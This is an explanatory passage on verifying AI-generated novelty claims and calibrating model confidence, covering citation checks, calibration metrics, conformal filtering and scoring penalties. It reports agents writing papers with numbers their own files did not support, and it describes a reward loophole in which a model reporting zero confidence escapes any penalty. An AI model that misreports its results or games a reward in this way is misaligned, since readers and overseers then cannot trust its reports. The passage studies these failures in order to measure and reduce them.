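The method is best suited to detecting claims broader than the result. If the inventor of the three-feature text classifier claims that it can assign labels absent from its training data, but the methods section only describes choosing among known labels, the comparison should reveal the mismatch. It can't reveal that somebody published the same classifier five years earlier, so an exact copy of an old paper would pass if it described its methods accurately.

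### Checking citations and numbers

A citation check has two steps. The first is to confirm that the cited work exists, usually with a quick database search. The second, which takes longer, is to read the work and confirm that it says what the author attributes to it. A citation can easily pass the first step and fail the second.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a similar problem with the numbers that AI agents report. They studied an experiment in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 recent scientific papers, with access to all the files the agents had produced. They manually labelled 211 numerical results from 18 of the agents' papers and found that the files didn't support 53 of them. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else, although such numbers are often described as fabricated. One was a standard deviation from a different experiment,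 which the paper gave as the error of the proposed method. Another came from a line recording how long a step had taken.

A tool that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would miss most of these mistakes. In two samples, this check accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the file. It then tries slightly different numbers in the same sentence and certifies the original number only if it matches better than all the alternatives.

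The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those (92%) were correct. It accepted seven of the 53 unsupported numbers, while Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19. But the checker certified only about a third of the correct numbers. More than half of the numbers it didn't certify were correct, so an unverified number isn't necessarily false. Likewise, a novelty claim that a tool can't verify may still be true.

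The study covers an agent's own results, so these rates don't carry over to citations, but the same kind of mistake can occur there. For example, a paper might correctly report that an earlier classifier reached 91% accuracy but take the figure from the wrong dataset, and then claim to be the first to reach 95%. A check that the cited paper exists and contains "91%" would miss the error.

Both steps can expose invented or misdescribed prior art, but neither will find a paper that the author left out.

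### What works without a new search

Looking for a source for each statement normally needs a new search, and so does PRISM. The other four methods don't need one, although checking citations means opening the cited works.

| Method | What it needs | False novelty claims it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model for a verdict | A description of the idea | Old ideas that the model doesn't recognise |
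| Comparing repeated answers | Several runs of the model | Claims that the model makes every time |
| Comparing claims with methods | The full paper | Old ideas that the paper describes accurately |
| Checking citations | The cited works | Ideas in earlier work that the paper doesn't cite |

A current model would probably recognise micro-batching from memory because it is so well known. The other three methods could easily fail to flag the AI Scientist's label, because the system might call the idea novel on every run, its code might really use micro-batching, and its citations might all be accurate. If the idea were a disguised copy of an obscure paper, the model's memory would probably fail too, and only a search could find the original.

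## Can the confidence attached to a novelty claim be calibrated?

A reader warned that a novelty claim looks doubtful still doesn't know how doubtful it is. An inventor deciding whether to pay for a patent application would want to know whether the invention has a 60% or a 95% chance of being new. Models readily give such numbers when asked, but the numbers are useful only if they are well calibrated.

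### Ten claims at 90%

To measure calibration, researchers group a model's statements by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its statements that were true. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages these gaps and gives larger groups more weight. With $N$ statements in $M$ groups, of which group $m$ contains $n_m$, the definition in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) amounts to

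$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share true}_m - \text{average confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ in each statement and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - z_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both the ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a model calls ten ideas new, each with 90% confidence, and a thorough search turns up earlier versions of four of them. All ten claims fall into one group, so the ECE is $|0.6 - 0.9| = 0.30$. The Brier score is $(6 \times 0.1^2 + 4 \times 0.9^2)/10 = 0.33$.

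| Confidence that each idea is new | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% for the six that survived, 10% for the other four | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The second row has a perfect ECE but doesn't help an inventor choose among the ten ideas. The third row is far more useful, although its ECE is worse. The Brier score rewards a model for telling new ideas from old ones, but it also rewards calibration, so a better Brier score doesn't show that calibration has improved, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out.

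Ten claims are also too few for a reliable measurement. A forecaster who correctly gave each of ten ideas a 60% chance would still have an average ECE of about 0.12, because the number that survive varies by chance. Even with more data, the ECE depends on where researchers draw the boundaries between groups. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that nobody can estimate it with guaranteed accuracy without assumptions about the data, and propose comparing statements with neighbouring confidence values instead. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster can sometimes expect a better score on the existing measures by reporting something other than the true probabilities.

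A well-calibrated model can still make many false claims. It could call ten old ideas new, attach 0% confidence to each claim, and have a calibration error of zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) uses this kind of case to argue that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination.

### Getting a number and correcting it

The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage, but the percentage is usually too high. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the stated confidence of four models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.27. A corrected measure based on the probabilities the models had assigned to their answers had an ECE of 0.03 to 0.11. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents consistently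 overestimated their success under all three methods it tested, and suggests this is because an agent tends to justify an action it has already committed to. The numbers still helped to rank the agents' attempts, and a ranking would be enough to decide which novelty claims to check first.

Some of this overconfidence seems to come from the later stages of training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but not after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared successive training stages of four small open models and found that overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was about nine percentage points higher after training on preferences between answers than before it.

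Agreement between repeated answers can also be used to measure confidence, in place of a stated percentage. In the simplest version, the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested this on 4,326 short factual questions. The published scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% of questions to 9%, while its correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. That is an improvement if a wrong answer is much worse than an abstention. The method would help much less with novelty claims, because a model can give the same wrong verdict every time.

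Researchers can also correct a model's confidence using past cases with known outcomes. A common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that converts a raw score $s$ into a probability:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}.$$

The past cases determine $a$ and $b$. If 60% of the ideas that a model had scored at 0.9 turned out to be new, a well-fitted curve would turn 0.9 into about 0.6. But the curve gives ideas with the same score the same probability, so it can move a model from the first row of the table to the second but never to the third. Reaching the third row requires better information about each idea.

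The correction also works best on cases like those used to fit it. Moon asked small open models whether their own answers were correct, rescaled the resulting probabilities, and let the models answer only if the probability exceeded a target. When the labels came from the same questions and the target was 50%, this method clearly beat a simple instruction to reply with an answer or "I abstain". When Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with a target of 75%, it did worse than the instruction. Both sets consisted of short factual questions, so they were much more alike than ideas in machine learning and ideas in chemistry are.

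Developers can instead train a model to report its uncertainty. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, trained agents that search for answers and attach a confidence $q$ to each one. One of the rewards they tested is

$$R = z - \lambda\,(q - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\lambda = 1$ and 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one costs 0.81. The squared term makes it best for the model to report its true chance of being right. It also has a loophole, because with 0% confidence a correct answer and a wrong one both earn zero. Xuan and colleagues therefore designed another reward under which every correct answer earns more than any wrong one. Their training reduced ECE by up to 68% compared with the baselines, and their best version remained about as accurate. However, training of this kind needs thousands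 of questions with an answer key, which novelty research doesn't have.

### Deleting claims to meet an error rate

Conformal methods start from the error rate a user will accept and delete the claims most likely to exceed it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied a version for answers that a model writes from reference documents. To allow an error in at most 10% of answers, a researcher with 99 past answers would:

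1. split each answer into single claims and label each claim true or false;
2. score each claim, for example by how strongly the reference text entails it;
3. find, for each answer, the lowest cut-off above which every claim is true;
4. sort the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the 90th;
5. delete every claim in a new answer that doesn't score above that cut-off.

With $n$ past answers and an accepted error rate $\alpha$, the position in step 4 is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Here it is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$.

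The method works because the new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, though nobody knows it. If the new answer is just like the other 99, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that its cut-off is no higher than the chosen one, in which case no false claims remain. The 90% is an average over many answers, so it isn't guaranteed for a particular answer or for every subject.

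A method that deletes claims can meet a strict target by deleting all of them, because an empty answer counts as free of error. Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often left empty or uninformative answers. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead samples answers that contain more high-confidence claims, or abstains, and its answers were more useful at the same level of accuracy. A system could also weaken a novelty claim, for example by replacing "this is the first method" with "we found no earlier method in these two databases".

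Deleting claims one at a time can also damage an argument. Suppose a model writes that the closest earlier text classifier can't assign unseen labels, and that the model's own method is therefore new. If the filter deletes the first claim and keeps the second, the second loses its only support. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a method that keeps a claim only if the remaining text still supports it. That method needs an accurate map of which claims depend on which, which may not exist.

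The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the past cases and the new one could swap places without changing the statistical pattern. Chen and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by setting the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and then applying it to answers from a smaller model. The share of error-free answers fell below the target, especially at strict levels and most sharply in mathematics. It also fell when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the past cases brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty.

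*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the task fixed and varied two settings in eight small models: how randomly they chose their words and how precisely their weights were stored. Tests that used the same settings throughout substantially overstated how reliable the models would be under different ones.

A new field is a much bigger change. A company might set its cut-off on machine-learning ideas from 2024 and then use it for battery chemistry. Most machine-learning papers are free to read online, so a high score may reflect a fairly complete search. In chemistry, more of the relevant work may be in patents and paywalled journals, and the same score could come from a search that missed most of it. The new idea's safe cut-off would then tend to rank near the top of the 100 instead of being equally likely to fall anywhere.

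Calibration can also become unreliable over time within a single field. An idea that was new in 2024 may be in print by 2026, and if the company still uses the same model, more of the prior art will have appeared after the model's training ended. The company could collect fresh cases for each field and year, but it would first have to find out which ideas in them were new.

### Making a wrong answer costly

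A model can also act on its confidence without reporting a number. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions for a test. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$.

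With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points, and the expected score at confidence $p$ is $4p - 3$. Calling an idea new therefore earns an average of 0.6 points at 90% confidence, zero at 75%, and −0.6 at 60%. The model that claimed all ten ideas were new would get 6 points for the six that survived and lose 12 for the other four, for a total of −6, while abstaining on all ten would have scored zero. Ordinary scoring, which doesn't penalize wrong guesses, would have given it 6 points. Some human exams have long used such penalties, including the JEE, an entrance exam for engineering colleges in India.

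Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right exceeds a given target and abstains otherwise. Current models don't do this well. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more often as the target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90%, each would have scored higher by never answering.

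Moon raises a more serious objection, that a model may abstain because of the prompt's wording and ignore the target. In tests of 12 versions of small open models, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a target of 75%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. The models hardly responded to the target even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct, so their failure wasn't only due to not knowing that probability.

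However, shortly before Moon's paper appeared, He, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that models can learn to follow a target with the right training. They traced earlier failures largely to a detail in the training method. The usual algorithm generates a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose half of the answers in a group are wrong and half are abstentions. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at 90%. But after the division, the wrong answers get −1 and the abstentions +1 in both cases, so the model can't learn from this group that the higher target calls for more caution.

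He and colleagues removed the division. Without it, the largest penalties could disrupt training, so they gradually reduced the rewards for high targets during training. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This counters the claim that a single model can't learn to respond to different targets. But its accuracy was still below the 90% target, and the test used questions with known answers.

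Users also rarely tell a chatbot how sure it needs to be. Supporters of confidence targets accept this, and suggest that other tests could measure whether a model can judge how serious a mistake would be. For novelty claims, a target is fairly easy to choose. A researcher who wants ideas to discuss over lunch might accept 50%, while an inventor about to pay a patent attorney might want 90%. The exact figure is somewhat arbitrary, but stating it lets everyone apply the same rule.

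A harder problem is that the scheme allows only three outcomes. If a model calls a proposal new when one of its contributions is old and two are new, the claim is only partly right. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this "false trichotomy", but defend it as better than a test that gives no credit for "I don't know". Scoring each contribution separately would help, but only if somebody knows which contributions are new.

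### Has anyone calibrated novelty judgements?

Two quick searches of arXiv, one for calibrated novelty judgements and one for calibrated patentability judgements, found no studies that ask a model for the probability that an idea is new and check those probabilities against earlier work. This is only weak evidence that no such studies exist.

The closest study, *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026), examines scores rather than probabilities. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated research ideas from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Their explanations included 61% to 80% of the points that human experts had made, but the models' ratings clustered at 3 and 4. Schopf and colleagues call this miscalibration, meaning a mismatch between a model's final rating and what its reasoning supports.

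They suspect that the models' internal activity contains information missing from their ratings. To test this, they had smaller open models reason about an idea, recorded their internal activity at the end of the reasoning, and trained a simple classifier to predict the human rating from it. On average, the classifier did 22% better than the best alternative for each model, including training the model itself on labelled examples. But its best F1 score was only 25.2 out of 100, compared with about 20 for random guessing. The clustering may also have a simpler explanation, which is that an unsure model that can give only one rating will have a smaller average error if it picks the middle. Asking for a probability for each of the five ratings would help to separate uncertainty from a tendency to avoid the extremes.

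Liu and colleagues did something close to calibration when they tried to choose a cut-off for their novelty check, ClaimNov. In a pilot, they tested different rules on 106 previously published ideas and 32 that they treated as new. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one rule caught none of the old ideas and rejected almost none of the new ones. A looser rule caught 82% of the old ideas but also rejected 78% of the new ones, so a rejection was almost no evidence that an idea was old. Moving the cut-off changes which errors a check makes, but it doesn't show how likely a particular verdict is to be wrong.

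### Labels that only get worse

All of these methods depend on knowing which past claims were true. But no later event confirms that an idea was new, so almost every correction reclassifies a supposedly new idea as old. Suppose the search that refuted four of the ten claims would find 80% of existing earlier work. Then the best estimate is that five of the ideas were old, including one of the six that the search did not refute. The true share of new ideas would be 50%, and the calibration error would be 0.40 instead of 0.30. Measured calibration therefore tends to make a model that often calls ideas new look better calibrated than it is, especially for recent claims, which people have had the least time to refute.

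The people who supply the labels also disagree, as Shahid and colleagues' two raters did even after agreeing on a written definition. If a model is certain of 100 verdicts and right about all of them, but ten of the labels are wrong, it will appear to be only 90% accurate and therefore overconfident. One way around this is to predict something observable, such as whether an examiner will allow a patent claim. That probability is useful to an applicant, but it is different from the probability that the invention is new.

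A model that is well calibrated in one field can be overconfident in another where fewer ideas are new. Suppose its 90% is well calibrated in a field where half of the ideas are new. The prior odds there are even, and evidence that justifies 90% confidence raises them to 9 to 1. In a crowded field where only one idea in five is new, the prior odds are 1 to 4, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 4, or 69%. This correction is simple if the evidence is equally informative in both fields and somebody knows what share of ideas in each is new. For most fields, estimating that share would take the same slow search for earlier work that the model was supposed to save.

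The confidence should also depend on the search. Xuan and colleagues found that giving a small model a search tool made it more confident when it was wrong. They tested it on questions that people had typed into a search engine. On the questions it got wrong both with and without the tool, its average confidence was 88% when it answered from memory and 95% after it was trained to use search. Its overall accuracy still rose from 16% to 43%. On mathematics problems, however, training the model to run code reduced its confidence in wrong answers from 97% to between 87% and 89%.

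Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback. Code either runs or fails, while search results are noisy and can make a wrong answer look well supported. They tested only one small model in this comparison, so the effect may differ in size for stronger ones. But a search for earlier versions of an idea gives even less feedback than an ordinary search, because a new idea and a bad query can both return nothing. If an idea has a 50% chance of being new, and a search that would catch only half of earlier work finds nothing, that chance rises to just 67%, so the model shouldn't be 90% confident. A calibration method for novelty claims should therefore consider which databases the model searched and how many known papers it found, as well as the model's own estimate.

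Patent records are probably the best place to try calibration, because every application has a date, a technical field and an examiner's decision. Researchers could fit a correction for each field on decisions up to 2024 and test it on decisions from 2026. They would have to repeat this for each model and workflow, because verdicts on patents vary so much from one to another.

### Words instead of percentages

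Until somebody has done that work, a precise percentage will usually be more precise than the evidence supports. Graded wording is more practical. A model that hasn't searched could write "I don't recall an earlier example, but I haven't looked." After a short search, it could write "six queries on Semantic Scholar found nothing closer than this 2019 paper." It could keep "probably new" for cases where the search also found most of the relevant papers that specialists already knew. Each phrase corresponds to a kind of evidence, and researchers could later check how often the novelty claims made with each phrase turned out to be correct.

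This helps only readers who take the wording into account. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* argues that it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer than to give it to people who ignore low-confidence warnings. For a novelty claim, the model can leave out the word "new" and still describe its search.
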